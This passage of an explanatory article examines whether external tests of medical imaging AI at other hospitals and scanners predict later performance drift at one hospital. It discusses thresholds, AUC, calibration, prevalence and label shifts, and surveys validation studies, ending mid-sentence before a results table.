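# Medical imaging AI on outside data and over time: what tests at new sites and scanners say about temporal drift

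## Two different measurements: performance elsewhere and performance later

Medical imaging AI is software that analyses X-rays, mammograms, CT and MRI scans and other medical images and gives a clinician a result, such as a probability of cancer or the outline of a tumour. Some hospitals buy it and others write their own. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026), for example, describes 17 algorithms that the Mayo Clinic, a large US hospital group, has released into its radiology practice since 2019. Before such software goes into use, its developers often test it on images from hospitals or scanners that contributed nothing to its development. That test measures performance elsewhere. A hospital that installs the software also needs to know about performance later, meaning how well the software will work there in two or three years, after the hospital has replaced a scanner and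 its mix of patients has changed somewhat. The first measurement may not predict the second.

### From an image to a flag

A typical classifier computes a single score from an image's pixel values, with higher scores for images that look more like disease. The software flags the case if the score is above the operating threshold. *Evolution of an Artificial Intelligence-Powered Application for Mammography* describes an application in Moscow that labels an examination "with pathology" when the score reaches the threshold and "no pathology" when it doesn't.

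Suppose this kind of software reads the mammograms of 10,000 women, 100 of whom have breast cancer. These counts are made up to keep the arithmetic easy.

| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | 80 | 495 | 575 |
| No flag | 20 | 9,405 | 9,425 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

In a group of 10,000 women of whom 100 have the condition, the prevalence, or share who have it, is 1%. Sensitivity is the share of diseased patients whom the software flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. Specificity is the share of healthy patients whom it does not flag, 9,405 of 9,900, or 95%. The recall rate in screening is the share of people whom the programme calls back for more tests. For software, it is the share the software would call back, 575 of 10,000, or just under 6%. (Machine-learning authors also use "recall" to mean sensitivity.) The positive predictive value is the share of flags that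 are right, 80 of 575, or about 14%. If prevalence doubled while the software, its sensitivity and its specificity stayed the same, it would flag 650 women and about a quarter of the flags would be right.

All of these figures except prevalence depend on the threshold, which researchers choose in different ways. The Moscow team chose the value that maximises the Youden index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus one. *Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography* sets the threshold so that the software's cancer detection rate matches that of radiologists who read each examination in pairs. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, object to the Youden index because it treats sensitivity and specificity as equally important, which they almost never are in medicine,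 and implicitly takes the prevalence as the best threshold. They would base the threshold on the consequences of the decision. For a model that estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant, a threshold of 10% means that the surgeon accepts up to nine needlessly extensive operations for each extensive one that a patient needed. Whatever the method, someone sets the threshold on one collection of images, and the software applies it to all later ones.

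The AUC, or area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random diseased case scores higher than a random healthy one, and it requires no threshold. The table contains 100 × 9,900 = 990,000 such pairs, and an AUC of 0.90 would mean that the woman with cancer has the higher score in 891,000 of them. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Since only the order of the scores counts, rescaling them without changing their order does not change the AUC. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues illustrate this with the ovarian model, which had an AUC of 0.91 on outside patients. If all its probabilities were divided by 100, the AUC would still be 0.91, but no woman's estimated risk would reach the 10% threshold.

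Calibration is how well predicted risks match observed frequencies. Among patients given a 5% risk, about one in twenty should turn out to have the disease. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) gives the example of a sepsis model from a hospital where 10% of patients develop the condition. In a hospital where 20% do, the model may underestimate risk even if it still ranks the patients correctly. Checking calibration catches this kind of failure.

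Filling in any column of the table requires knowing who has cancer. The reference standard is what counts as the true answer for a case, such as a biopsy, follow-up or a radiologist's report, and it often arrives late. A woman who is not recalled has no biopsy, so a missed cancer may stay out of the statistics until she develops symptoms or comes to the next screening round. Label delay is the time between the software's output and the arrival of the true answer. A hospital can calculate the recall rate the same evening because that requires only the row totals, but it must wait for the true answers to calculate sensitivity. Hospitals can shorten the wait by using substitutes for the true answer. The American College of Radiology (2026), the main professional society of US radiologists, runs a registry that compares AI outputs with labels that a language model extracts from radiologists'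 reports. This measures agreement with the radiologist, so a cancer that both missed counts as a success.

### The usual sequence of evaluation

Developers first split their labelled images into three sets, as Castro, Walker and Glocker explain in *Causality matters in medical imaging* (2020). The model learns from the training set, and developers use the validation set to watch for overfitting during training. They hold back the test set until the end and use it to get the main performance figure they report. This internal test uses images from the same hospitals and scanners as the training images, so it mainly shows that the model has learned more than the particular cases it was trained on.

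An external dataset, also called an unseen dataset, contains images from a hospital, scanner or country that contributed nothing to the model's development. The site gap is the difference between performance on that dataset and performance on the development test set. Clinical statisticians use a wider category, external validation. In *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) divide it into geographic validation, with patients from another place, and temporal validation, with patients from the same place at another time. Temporal validation is closer to what a hospital wants to know, though it is still usually one test at one later date. Van Calster and colleagues argue that patients and measurement procedures vary between places and keep changing over time, so a single external validation is "only a snapshot". They also question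 some journals' rule that a paper on a new model must include an external validation, since the rule may tempt researchers to publish the one setting where the result was good.

A hospital that plans to use the software should then check it on its own patients. The American College of Radiology's *ACR-SIIM Practice Parameter for Imaging Artificial Intelligence*, a guidance document approved in 2026, calls this step local acceptance testing and asks for local images from a variety of scanner makes, models and protocols. The check can be retrospective, on stored images, or silent, on live ones. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* reports a UK project in which the software first ran in "shadow mode", processing current patients' images while radiologists and clinicians saw none of its output. The scoping review *Clinical AI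 Beyond Development* places silent trials between retrospective validation and unrestricted live use, and finds that nobody has yet standardised them. A hospital may also adjust the operating threshold at this stage, which *From plug-and-play to institution-calibrated radiology AI* recommends where local results call for it. After such a change, the previously published sensitivity and specificity no longer describe the software as that hospital runs it.

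The tool then enters routine use, with some form of surveillance. *Does It Work, Help, and Stay? (2025)*, a framework for radiology departments, divides the same path into validation, deployment and postdeployment surveillance, and adds an ongoing assessment of whether the tool is worth its cost.

### Temporal drift, input change and updates

Temporal drift is the change in an unchanged model's performance at the same site between two dates. Each part of the definition excludes something.

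Measuring temporal drift requires a baseline from the same site. A common rule, which Guan and colleagues write out formally, is to raise an alarm when current performance falls more than a set margin below performance on a validation dataset. Suppose the AUC was 0.92 on the development test set, 0.87 in a hospital's first months of use and 0.86 three years later. The total loss is 0.06, but only 0.01 of it is temporal drift, because the other 0.05 was already present in the first months of use. Comparing only with the development figure could make the whole loss look like decay over time.

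Drift can also be an improvement, and its speed varies. *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models* (Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues, 2026) presents the consensus view of a working group hosted by the UK medicines and devices regulator. The group suggests that gradual drift typically takes five to ten years and abrupt drift takes days or weeks. The American College of Radiology's definition is narrower and covers only gradual decline, so it would exclude a sudden drop in performance after a scanner upgrade.

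Input change, which many papers call data drift, is a change in the images or patients reaching the model, whether or not performance changes. It is much easier to monitor than performance because hospitals can detect it without any true answers, by comparing this month's images or scores with those of a reference period. But it is weaker evidence about how well the model is working. *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, a study of monitoring in chest radiography, cites earlier work in which signals from images and outputs reacted differently from aggregate performance. Measured performance may also change while the images stay the same, for example if doctors revise the criteria for a diagnosis.

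Temporal drift is defined here for an unchanged model, so it excludes the effects of vendor updates. In its glossary of AI terms, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) contrasts a locked model with a continual-learning model, which may give a different output for the same input after an update. Many vendors of locked models also release new versions. If a hospital's sensitivity rises after version 3 replaces version 2, the hospital has compared two products and has no evidence about drift in either. Rotalinti and colleagues count a manufacturer's change of the decision threshold among the causes of drift. By the definition used here it is a product change, because the same image can now get a different flag. An update to the scanner's software changes the images but not the AI model, so any change in performance that follows is temporal drift. Telling these cases apart later requires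 a record of dates and versions. The American College of Radiology asks vendors to announce new versions in advance and practices to keep an inventory of the version or build they run.

### What changes at a hospital

Acquisition shift is a change in the scanner, protocol, reconstruction or image-processing software a hospital uses to make its images. Rotalinti and colleagues cite a software update to mammography equipment that changed how the images looked and tripled the recall rate of an unchanged AI system.

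Case mix is the make-up of the patients examined, including their age, the type and severity of their disease, and the reason for the scan. *The silent trial* describes a silent trial of a model that reads images of obstructed kidneys. The patients in the trial averaged 35 weeks of age, compared with 61 weeks in the original training set.

Prevalence can differ widely among datasets for the same task. *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses* used datasets in which 27 of 103, 36 of 78, and 447 of 449 masses were malignant. Any estimate of specificity from the last dataset is based on two benign cases.

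The reference standard changes when different people or rules supply the answers. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues describe a test in which seven expert radiologists checked 100 chest X-rays for pneumonia and agreed unanimously on 52. If a hospital changed the radiologists who label its images, its software's measured accuracy could change for that reason alone.

Workflow covers how images reach the software and what people do with the output. In *Considering the missing science of retraining and maintenance in medical artificial intelligence*, Ong, Struyven and colleagues (2026) describe an eye-imaging platform whose upgrade changed its underlying database, which in turn changed the metadata and resolution of exported scans. Such an upgrade can change the exported files even if the patients and cameras stay the same.

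Statisticians classify the same events by which part of the joint distribution of images X and answers Y has changed. In covariate shift, the distribution of images, P(X), changes while P(Y|X) stays fixed. In label shift, or prevalence shift, P(Y) changes while diseased and healthy patients each look as they did before. In concept shift, P(Y|X) itself changes, so the correct answer for the same image changes. Castro and colleagues argue that this classification is too coarse for imaging, and add a variable Z for the patient's real anatomy, which the scanner records imperfectly. A new scanner changes P(X|Z), and a new population changes P(Z). Both change P(X), but they need different remedies. Their scheme also includes manifestation shift, in which the disease itself appears differently in the body, and annotation shift, in which people label the same image differently.

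These changes usually occur together. Castro and colleagues imagine a prostate model trained on research scans of mostly younger men from a 3-tesla MRI machine, then used in clinics with 1.5-tesla machines and older patients. Both acquisition and case mix differ, and the model may even have learned to treat image quality as a sign of cancer risk.

### One word for two comparisons

That example compares two places. If one hospital had instead replaced its scanners and its patients had aged, it would compare two dates. Many authors would call both situations drift. Ong and colleagues divide data drift into "temporal drift" and "setting drift". Rotalinti and colleagues use drift as a broad term and list both spatial and temporal changes in the population among its causes. *Agent-Based Output Drift Detection for Breast Cancer Response Prediction (2025)* concerns differences among the hospitals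 that one system serves, and the kidney researchers used "dataset drift" for the difference between their training set and their trial.

Dombrowski, Prenner and Kainz (2024) note in their survey, *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis*, that papers define data drift differently and use several terms for the same concept. They define it as change over time, but list biased selection of training images among its main causes, and that mismatch exists before the software is first used. Others treat drift only as change over time, including the FDA in a request for public comment on "performance drift", as reported in 24x7, a trade magazine for hospital equipment staff.

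Guan and colleagues distinguish variation between environments from variation within one. They also show why the two are easily confused, since the mathematics for testing whether two collections of images differ is the same whether the collections come from two hospitals or from two years. That equivalence applies only to detecting a difference, so the size of a performance loss in one comparison can't be assumed to hold in the other. A site gap is performance at an outside hospital minus performance on the development test set. Temporal drift is performance at one hospital three years after installation minus performance at that hospital in its first months, and neither of those two numbers appears in the site gap. This leaves open what a hospital that already runs the software can infer about its own third year from a drop reported on an external dataset.

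## Why the two measurements can disagree

Let R(S, t) stand for the performance of one unchanged model at site S on date t, by whichever measure matters to the hospital, such as AUC, sensitivity or recall rate. The two quantities are then:

site gap = R(site B, time 0) − R(development data, time 0)

temporal drift = R(site A, time 1) − R(site A, time 0)

Site A is the hospital that runs the software, site B is the outside hospital in the published test, and a negative value is a loss. The two formulas are most alike when hospital A also supplied the development data, because R(development data, time 0) and R(site A, time 0) are then nearly equal. Using the site gap to forecast drift then means assuming that R(site A, time 1) will equal R(site B, time 0), or that the model will perform as well at hospital A in three years as it does at hospital B today. That might be a fair guess for a hospital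 about to install the same scanners as hospital B, but most hospitals have no particular reason to expect it.

### What the forecast assumes

Anyone who reads a site gap as a forecast of drift needs four things to hold:

- The factors that separate site B from the development data are the ones that will change at site A.
- They will change by a similar amount.
- Both comparisons treat the operating threshold in the same way.
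- Both comparisons use the same reference standard.

The factors that lower a model's accuracy at a new site are often different from those that change over time. *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (2024) examines a model that predicts hospital readmission. Its accuracy fell from 70% in a general patient population to 53% in people with heart failure, mainly because the mix of inputs was different. A hospital that keeps admitting the same kinds of patients won't see that change. Comparing averages wasn't enough to find the cause, because nearly every variable had a significantly different average in the two populations. A finer breakdown assigned the largest contributions to two groups of diagnoses and almost nothing to most of the other variables.

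The size of the gap varies just as much. Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, trained seven types of neural network on each of four public chest X-ray archives and tested every model on all four. One network trained on PadChest, a Spanish archive, had an AUC of 0.944 on PadChest's test set but 0.814, 0.646 and 0.578 on the three American archives. The Spanish hospital cannot tell from these three site gaps, which range from −0.13 to −0.37, which one to expect from its own next scanner, if any. *Pitfalls of single-study external validation* reports the same problem for a model that predicts recovery after a type of brain haemorrhage. Its c-statistic (another name for AUC) averaged 0.74 but ranged from 0.52 to 0.84 across patient cohorts.

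Researchers also handle thresholds in opposite ways. Rafferty and Rajan set each threshold on the source archive and applied it unchanged everywhere else. In *On the limits of cross-domain generalization in automated X-ray prediction*, Cohen, Hashir and colleagues (2020) chose the best threshold for each dataset they tested, to rule out a badly placed threshold as the cause of poor results. Both choices suit their purposes, but a hospital measuring drift needs results under the policy it will follow, which may be to leave the threshold alone for years or to reset it after every equipment upgrade.

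### A scanner update that leaves the AUC alone

Suppose the software's scores are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, with mean 0 among healthy women and mean 2 among women with cancer. The threshold is 1.28, and 0.8% of the women have cancer. The difference between the score of a random woman with cancer and that of a random healthy woman has mean 2 and standard deviation √2, so the AUC is Φ(2/√2), or 0.92, where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution. Sensitivity is Φ(2 − 1.28), or 76%, and specificity is Φ(1.28), or 90%.

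Then the manufacturer updates the scanner's image-processing software, the images become slightly crisper, and every score rises by 0.7. Nobody has touched the AI model. For 10,000 women screened, the figures are:

| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Sensitivity | 76% | 92% |
| Specificity | 90% | 72% |
| Recall rate | 10.6% | 28.6% |
| Women with cancer flagged, of 80 | 61 | 74 |
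| Healthy women flagged, of 9,920 | 995 | 2,787 |

The AUC is the same because the scores keep their order. The software now finds 13 more cancers and flags almost 1,800 more healthy women, which could overwhelm a screening unit. Rotalinti and colleagues cite a disturbance of about this size, a mammography update after which an AI system's recall rate tripled. A shift of 0.7 in the other direction would be more dangerous and less noticeable. The recall rate would drop to 2.8% and sensitivity to 51%, but the AUC would still be 0.92.

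Now suppose that hospital B already had the new image processing when researchers ran the external test. If they reported only the AUC, the site gap would be zero and hospital A would expect no drift. If they reported specificity at the original threshold, the site gap would be −18 percentage points, the same as the drift hospital A would see if it kept that threshold. If hospital A instead raised its threshold to 1.98 after the update, all its figures would return to their original values and the drift would be zero. The images and the model are the same in each case, so these results differ only because of the metric and the threshold.

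You can't tell from the recall rate alone why it changed. If every score rose by 0.1, the recall rate would go from 10.6% to 12.4%. It would also reach 12.4% if the scores didn't shift but prevalence rose from 0.8% to 3.6%, as might happen if a clinic began to take patients with symptoms. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) makes the same point about imaging in general, that a change in the images and a change in disease frequency can alter the distribution of a model's outputs in similar ways. Raising the threshold would correct the shift in scores, but at the clinic with more disease it would cause the software to miss more cancers.

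### How a site gap can overstate later drift

A new site usually brings different patients and practices as well as different scanners. Pritha, Wang and Hu (2026), in *Auditing Liver Fibrosis Staging under Scanner Shift*, analysed liver MRI data from three scanners. On one scanner, 38% of patients had cirrhosis, against 61% and 52% on the other two. The researchers trained models on two scanners and tested on the third, then compared the results with a test in which all three scanners contributed training cases. They measured performance with the C index, the probability that the model gives the higher score to the patient with the more advanced disease. Holding out a scanner lowered the C index by 0.10 for their neural network and by 0.16 for a simpler model based on shape and texture measurements. The new scanner may not explain the whole drop, because leaving out a scanner also left out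 its patients, and leaving out the largest group removed half of the 460 examinations from training. A hospital that replaces a machine keeps most of its patients, its referral rules and its radiologists, so its model's performance could fall much less.

External datasets often contain a different share of diseased patients, sometimes because researchers enriched them to obtain enough positive cases. *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (van Amsterdam, 2024) proves that a diagnostic model's sensitivity, specificity and AUC stay fixed if prevalence changes while the diseased and the healthy each look as they did before. Sensitivity involves only diseased patients and specificity only healthy ones, so the ratio between the two groups does not affect them. Calibration does change. In the mammography example, a score of exactly 1.28 means a 1.4% chance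 of cancer at a prevalence of 0.8%, but a 64% chance in a test set that is half cancers.

Measures that mix patients with and without the condition depend on prevalence, as calibration does. *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) gives accuracy and the F1 score as examples and finds them among the most common measures in medical image analysis. F1 combines sensitivity with the share of flags that are correct. In Rafferty and Rajan's processed data, pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, accounts for 1,462 of 14,180 labels in CheXpert and 48 of 20,817 in PadChest. With the same score curves and threshold, the model from the mammography example would have an F1 of 0.58 at CheXpert's prevalence and 0.03 at PadChest's. Rafferty and Rajan found larger and more frequent external losses in F1 than in AUC, and concluded that the change of dataset harms calibration and the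 detection of positive cases more than it harms ranking. That is probably partly right, but some of the loss in F1 may come from the difference in prevalence alone. Such a loss would recur at the home hospital only if pneumothorax became rarer there.

The theorem also assumes that the disease causes the image, and imaging studies often break this assumption. It holds if the reference standard is a biopsy, but if the reference standard is a radiologist's reading of the same image, the image causes the label. Castro and colleagues suggest identifying such cases by asking whether editing the image beforehand could have changed the label. For these cases, van Amsterdam's results predict the opposite pattern, in which a new mix of patients changes the AUC but leaves a well-calibrated model calibrated. Many chest X-ray labels come from radiologists' reports, so a change in a model's AUC from one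 archive to another may reflect only a different mix of easy and hard images.

Labels are another source of overstatement because each archive has its own. Cohen and colleagues compared the original labels in the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) archive with labels that other teams later gave the same images. For pneumonia, agreement between the two sets was as low as 10% F1. For "infiltration", a vague term for hazy areas in the lung, performance was inverted between the NIH archive and PadChest, so a model trained on one ranked the other's cases in the wrong order. Cohen and colleagues argued that poor transfer between archives comes from a shift in labels, not images, mainly because models transferred well on more than half of the findings and very unevenly on the rest. They would not expect this pattern if only the images had changed.

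That inference is not certain, because a difference in contrast might hide a faint infiltrate but leave an enlarged heart visible, so image changes could also produce uneven results. But the relabelling results do not depend on that inference, and they show that part of a site gap can come from two groups of people labelling the same image differently. When a hospital tests its software three years later against its own department's reports, most of that disagreement is absent, unless the department has changed its criteria or many of its staff.

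An external test may also use a threshold that a sensible hospital would change. In the liver study, the neural network's accuracy for cirrhosis at the default cut-off of 0.5 was 62%, 39% and 48% on the three scanners, the same as if it had classified every patient as non-cirrhotic. When Pritha and colleagues tuned the threshold on labels from the new scanner, accuracy on the scanner with 39% rose to 74%. The 74% is somewhat inflated because they tuned and tested on the same patients, but the network's scores were identical in both calculations. Rafferty and Rajan argue that the fixed threshold is realistic because hospitals can rarely recalibrate a model taken from elsewhere. If so, patients would experience the drop measured at the fixed threshold. But a department that follows the newer advice to adjust the threshold during local acceptance testing removes much of the loss before time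 0, and that loss cannot then recur as drift.

Finally, a model may rely on a shortcut, a feature that happens to be associated with disease at one hospital. Van Calster and colleagues describe a hip-fracture model whose AUC fell from 0.78 to 0.52 when researchers matched patients with and without fractures on personal characteristics and hospital variables such as scanner model. Testing this model at a hospital that assigns patients to scanners differently would reveal a large site gap. At the original hospital, its AUC could stay at 0.78 for years, as long as patients were assigned to scanners in the same way.

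### Taking a site gap apart

If several factors make up a site gap, the useful question for hospital A is which of them it will meet. Take an invented model with an AUC of 0.92 on its development data and 0.83 at hospital B, a site gap of −0.09. Researchers might divide it like this:

| Step | AUC at hospital B | Loss explained |
|---|---|---|
| Result as published | 0.83 | |
| Hospital A's radiologists relabel hospital B's images | 0.87 | 0.04, labels |
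| Researchers weight hospital B's patients to match hospital A's in age and severity | 0.90 | 0.03, case mix |
| Remaining distance to 0.92 | | 0.02, scanner |

Hospital A now buys the scanner that hospital B uses. Hospital A's patients and radiologists stay the same, so the best forecast for its AUC is 0.90, not 0.83. The published gap between the two sites is more than four times the drift that follows.

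This arithmetic assumes that the order of the steps doesn't change the shares and that the last row measures only the scanner. Real data may not satisfy either assumption. If hospital B's labels are least reliable for elderly patients, for example, weighting the patients before relabelling them will give different numbers. The last row also includes every effect that nobody measured, so calling it "scanner" is a guess, and the guess can be wrong. Pritha and colleagues' shape-and-texture model had an AUC of 0.171 for cirrhosis on a new scanner, mainly because an error in their own software cut out an empty region in place of the liver.

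*Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) divides a drop in performance more formally, into parts due to concept shift and covariate shift. It looks at the kinds of cases that occur in both datasets. Any loss on those shared cases must come from a changed relation between input and answer (concept shift), and the rest comes from cases that are common in one dataset and rare in the other (covariate shift). A partial version of this division exists for the 104 heart-disease models that Van Calster and colleagues discuss. The models' median AUC was 0.76 in the development data and 0.64 in external tests. Adjusting for differences between the patients raised the external figure to 0.68, so about a third of the loss was due to case mix. The external data came from clinical trials, which enrol unusually similar patients, and similar patients are harder to rank. A hospital would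 see that part of the loss only if its own patients became more alike.

The parts of the site gap may also have opposite signs. If hospital B's patients are easier to classify, which adds 0.05 to the AUC, and its scanner takes 0.05 away, then the site gap is zero. When hospital A buys that scanner, the AUC there falls by the full 0.05, because hospital A's patients are the same as before.

### How a site gap can understate later drift

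A model can look sound during the period an external test covers and deteriorate afterwards. Van Calster and colleagues give the example of EuroSCORE, a formula that estimates the risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery. Between 2001 and 2011, the observed death rate in Great Britain and Ireland fell from 4.1% to 2.8%, while the average predicted risk rose from 5.6% to 7.6%. The formula therefore overstated risk by a factor of about 1.4 at the start and about 2.7 by the end. The AUC moved between 0.79 and 0.85 with no steady decline. A single test in 2001 would have shown a moderate, easily corrected error, and the AUC alone would have shown no problem in any year.

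Two recent proposals replace the single number with a series. *Drift Happens* (2026), a study of how change over time affects different neural networks, arranges results in a matrix with a row for each date at which training data ended and a column for each evaluation period. *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* (2026) defines an "aging effect" for clinical models. For each test year, it takes the AUC of a model trained that year, subtracts the AUC of a model trained some years earlier, and divides by how far the newer model's AUC exceeds 0.5. If the newer model scores 0.85 and a three-year-old one 0.82, the effect is 0.03 / 0.35, or about 9%. The researchers calculate this separately at the hospital group where they trained the models and at Duke, an outside site, so that the effect of a model's age is not mixed with the effect of moving it. The aging effect is not the same as temporal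 drift, however, because if patients became harder for old and new models alike to diagnose, the hospital would see performance fall while the aging effect stayed at zero.

The site gap may not describe "time 0", because many external datasets are old. The chest X-rays in MIMIC-CXR date from 2011 to 2016, those in PadChest from 2009 to 2017, and those in CheXpert from 2002 to 2017. A developer who tests on them in 2026 measures performance on images that are at least nine years old. Rafferty and Rajan add that most public archives reduced the resolution of their images and altered the contrast before release, so the images differ from those a current scanner produces. None of these three datasets includes a case of COVID-19 or an image from a detector that reached the market after 2017, so testing on them cannot estimate how either would affect the model.

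Old samples aren't necessarily a problem. *Validation of an AI-based end-to-end model for prostate pathology* (2026) reports how well a model's grading of prostate biopsies agreed with the reference grades, by year of collection. Agreement, where 1 is perfect, was 0.83 for samples from 1998 to 2001 and 0.87 for samples from 2012 to 2015. In samples from a single Swedish source, it stayed between 0.86 and 0.90. The researchers balanced the grades across periods, which was the right way to isolate the ageing of the samples, but it means the comparison cannot show what happens if a clinic starts to see more low-grade cancers.

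Even a test that spans the right years can hide a sudden change if the researchers pool the results. Suppose the scanner update in the mammography example happened at hospital B at the end of October, and the test set covers the whole calendar year. The recall rate is 10.6% for the first ten months and 28.6% for the last two, so the pooled rate is 13.6%. The pooled AUC is 0.914 instead of 0.921. Neither pooled figure looks alarming, but hospital A will have a recall rate of 28.6% after its own update.

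Pritha and colleagues give a real example of how pooling conceals a fault. The software error that cut out an empty region affected 115 of their 460 examinations. On two scanners, 74 of the 93 affected patients had cirrhosis, while on the third none of the 22 did. When all scanners contributed to training, the shape-and-texture model scored 0.726 on the third scanner, which looked acceptable. When trained on only the other two, it scored 0.171, evidently because it had learned to treat a blank region as a sign of cirrhosis. They also injected 24 kinds of artificial error into the features. These errors never changed the C index by more than 0.013 in pooled testing, but the result on a held-out scanner fell by as much as 0.090.

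Researchers also leave images out of datasets. Castro and colleagues list quality control, such as the removal of noisy or low-contrast scans, among the ways that a dataset comes to differ from the population it represents. A hospital can't leave out patients whose scans are poor. Suppose the software returns no result for 3% of women with cancer at installation and for 10% after a change of detector, while its sensitivity on the images it does process stays at 76%. Sensitivity over all women with cancer then falls from 74% to 68%, but a test set that contains only readable images would show no change.

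Testing on archived images also skips the steps by which images reach the software in a working hospital. Ötles, Oh and Li (2021), in *Mind the Performance Gap*, studied a model that predicts hospital infections from patient records, not images. It had an AUC of 0.778 on stored records from 2019–20 and did slightly worse in live use in 2020–21. They separated the loss due to changes in patients and care from the loss due to the way the live system retrieved and transformed the data. The loss from data handling was larger, even though the live year fell in the pandemic. An outside dataset would not have revealed this loss, since researchers usually receive such data already extracted and cleaned. Similar problems can occur in imaging, for example when a hospital renames a scanning protocol and the software stops receiving some of its examinations.

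Tests on archived images also cannot show how clinicians respond to the software. Van Calster and colleagues point out that a successful risk model can make its own predictions look wrong, because clinicians treat the patients it flags and so prevent some of the predicted events. *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation* (Youssef, Pencina and colleagues, 2023) adds that staff interpret and act on the same output differently from team to team and from year to year. For imaging software, these responses can also affect the reference standard. If radiologists order more biopsies for flagged patients, they confirm more of the cancers that the software found and fewer of those it missed, so measured sensitivity rises although the software has not improved. Youssef and colleagues conclude that hospitals should validate locally before installation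 and repeat the validation at intervals. Their case against external tests is strongest where a model depends on how a hospital works, and somewhat weaker for software that uses only image data.

Some external datasets have already influenced the model they are used to test. The neural network in the liver study did better on the third scanner when that scanner was absent from training (an AUC of 0.717 for cirrhosis) than when it was present (0.587). Pritha and colleagues suggest this happened because they had used that scanner as a check while designing the network, so its patients had already influenced the design. A developer who tries several versions on the same outside dataset and keeps the best one will report a site gap that is too small.

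A shortcut can also make a site gap look too small. Suppose both hospitals use portable X-ray machines for their sickest patients, and the model has learned to treat portable images as a sign of pneumonia. The model does well on the external test at hospital B because both hospitals follow the same practice, so the test doesn't reveal the shortcut. Two years later, hospital A begins to use portable machines for routine patients too, and the model starts to flag healthy people.

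### When the two measurements agree

The two measurements agree when hospital A goes through the same change that separates hospital B from the development data, and hospital B differs from that data in little else. Agreement is probably closest in a hospital group that shares protocols, radiologists and a patient population, and replaces its scanners one site at a time. Performance at the first site to switch is then a good forecast of performance at the last, provided all the sites follow the same threshold policy.

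The two measurements also agree when the model is insensitive to whatever varies. *Validation of prediction models* examined a formula for the risk of death in patients hospitalised with heart failure. The effect of each predictor hardly varied between hospitals or between periods, but the baseline risk varied substantially across both. An external test would therefore have correctly predicted that, over time, the ranking of patients would hold up but the predicted probabilities would need correction. The effects were probably stable because the predictors describe the patient's own condition, which works in much the same way in different places and years. An image score also depends on the scanner, and there is no comparable reason to expect the scanner's effect to stay constant.

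A small site gap is therefore reassuring only if hospital B was really different. Van Amsterdam offers a way to check this. If only the case mix differs between two hospitals, a diagnostic model should keep its AUC but lose some calibration. If neither changes, the two settings were probably too similar for the test to reveal much. Evidence for this theory in diagnostic models is thin so far. In a review of heart-disease models, the change in AUC between the original study and later tests varied about eight times as much for models that predict future events as for diagnostic ones. This fits the theory, but only 11 of the 342 models were diagnostic, and the review had no figures on calibration. The check also covers only case mix. A scanner that adds 0.7 to every score would also change calibration and leave AUC the same, so a hospital needs to know the cause before changing the threshold.

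## Studies that test software at other hospitals and on other scanners

Most external tests of imaging software find a loss. Yu, Mohajer and Eng (2022), in *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis*, collected 83 studies published between January 2015 and April 2021 in which researchers tested deep learning algorithms (neural networks with many layers) on outside images. Of the 86 algorithms in these studies, 70 did worse on the external dataset than on the internal test. On a scale where a perfect score is 1, the changes were:

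| Change from internal to external test | Algorithms | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No decrease | 16 | 19% |
| Decrease of less than 0.05 | 28 | 33% |
| Decrease of 0.05 to just under 0.10 | 21 | 24% |
| Decrease of 0.10 or more | 21 | 24% |

If external images were no harder than internal ones, about 43 of the 86 algorithms would do worse on them by chance, so the 70 that did are too many to be an accident. The typical size of the loss is less certain. Yu and colleagues could not pool the results because the studies covered different diseases and used different measures. The external datasets were also usually smaller than the internal ones, and researchers may have left some results unpublished. Some internal scores are probably a little too high as well, because a team that builds several models and publishes the one with the best internal score has chosen partly for luck, which does not carry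 over to new images, even from the same hospital.

An older survey, *Radiology artificial intelligence*, covers 535 papers from 2015 to 2019. In the 77 that allowed a direct comparison, performance fell by 6% on average in external validation, with individual results ranging from a 4% gain to a 44% loss.

Yu and colleagues found no study characteristic associated with a larger loss of performance on outside data, which would have helped hospitals predict which algorithms will lose most. The trade outlet Radiology Business reported in *Most imaging AI algorithms perform unimpressively in external validation exercises* that neither the size of the development dataset nor the number of institutions that supplied it made a significant difference. Yu and colleagues also distrusted the algorithms that improved on outside data. The largest improvement in their review came on a public collection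 of breast ultrasound images that contained very straightforward examples.

Newer reviews show how seldom researchers report both internal and external results. *Machine Learning for diagnosis of malignant thyroid nodules based on thyroid ultrasound* began with 211 full papers and excluded 184, most of them because they had no external dataset. *Deep Learning Algorithms Versus Radiologists in Digital Breast Tomosynthesis*, a 2026 review of software for three-dimensional mammograms, includes 13 studies, and only one reported both kinds of result. *Performance and Clinical Utility of Deep Learning*, also from 2026, instead compares groups of studies of software that detects macular degeneration, an eye disease, on photographs of the retina. Nine studies with external validation had a pooled sensitivity of 0.91, and five without it had 0.90. This is weak evidence that the software stays accurate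 at new sites, because the two groups tested different algorithms on different patients. Each algorithm's sensitivity could have fallen by 0.03 at a new site without the comparison showing it.

### Models that recognised the hospital

Part of a site gap can come from an internal score that was too high to begin with. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained neural networks on chest X-rays from the NIH and from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and kept images from Indiana University for external testing. Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, according to their labels, but in only 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana images. The AUCs were:

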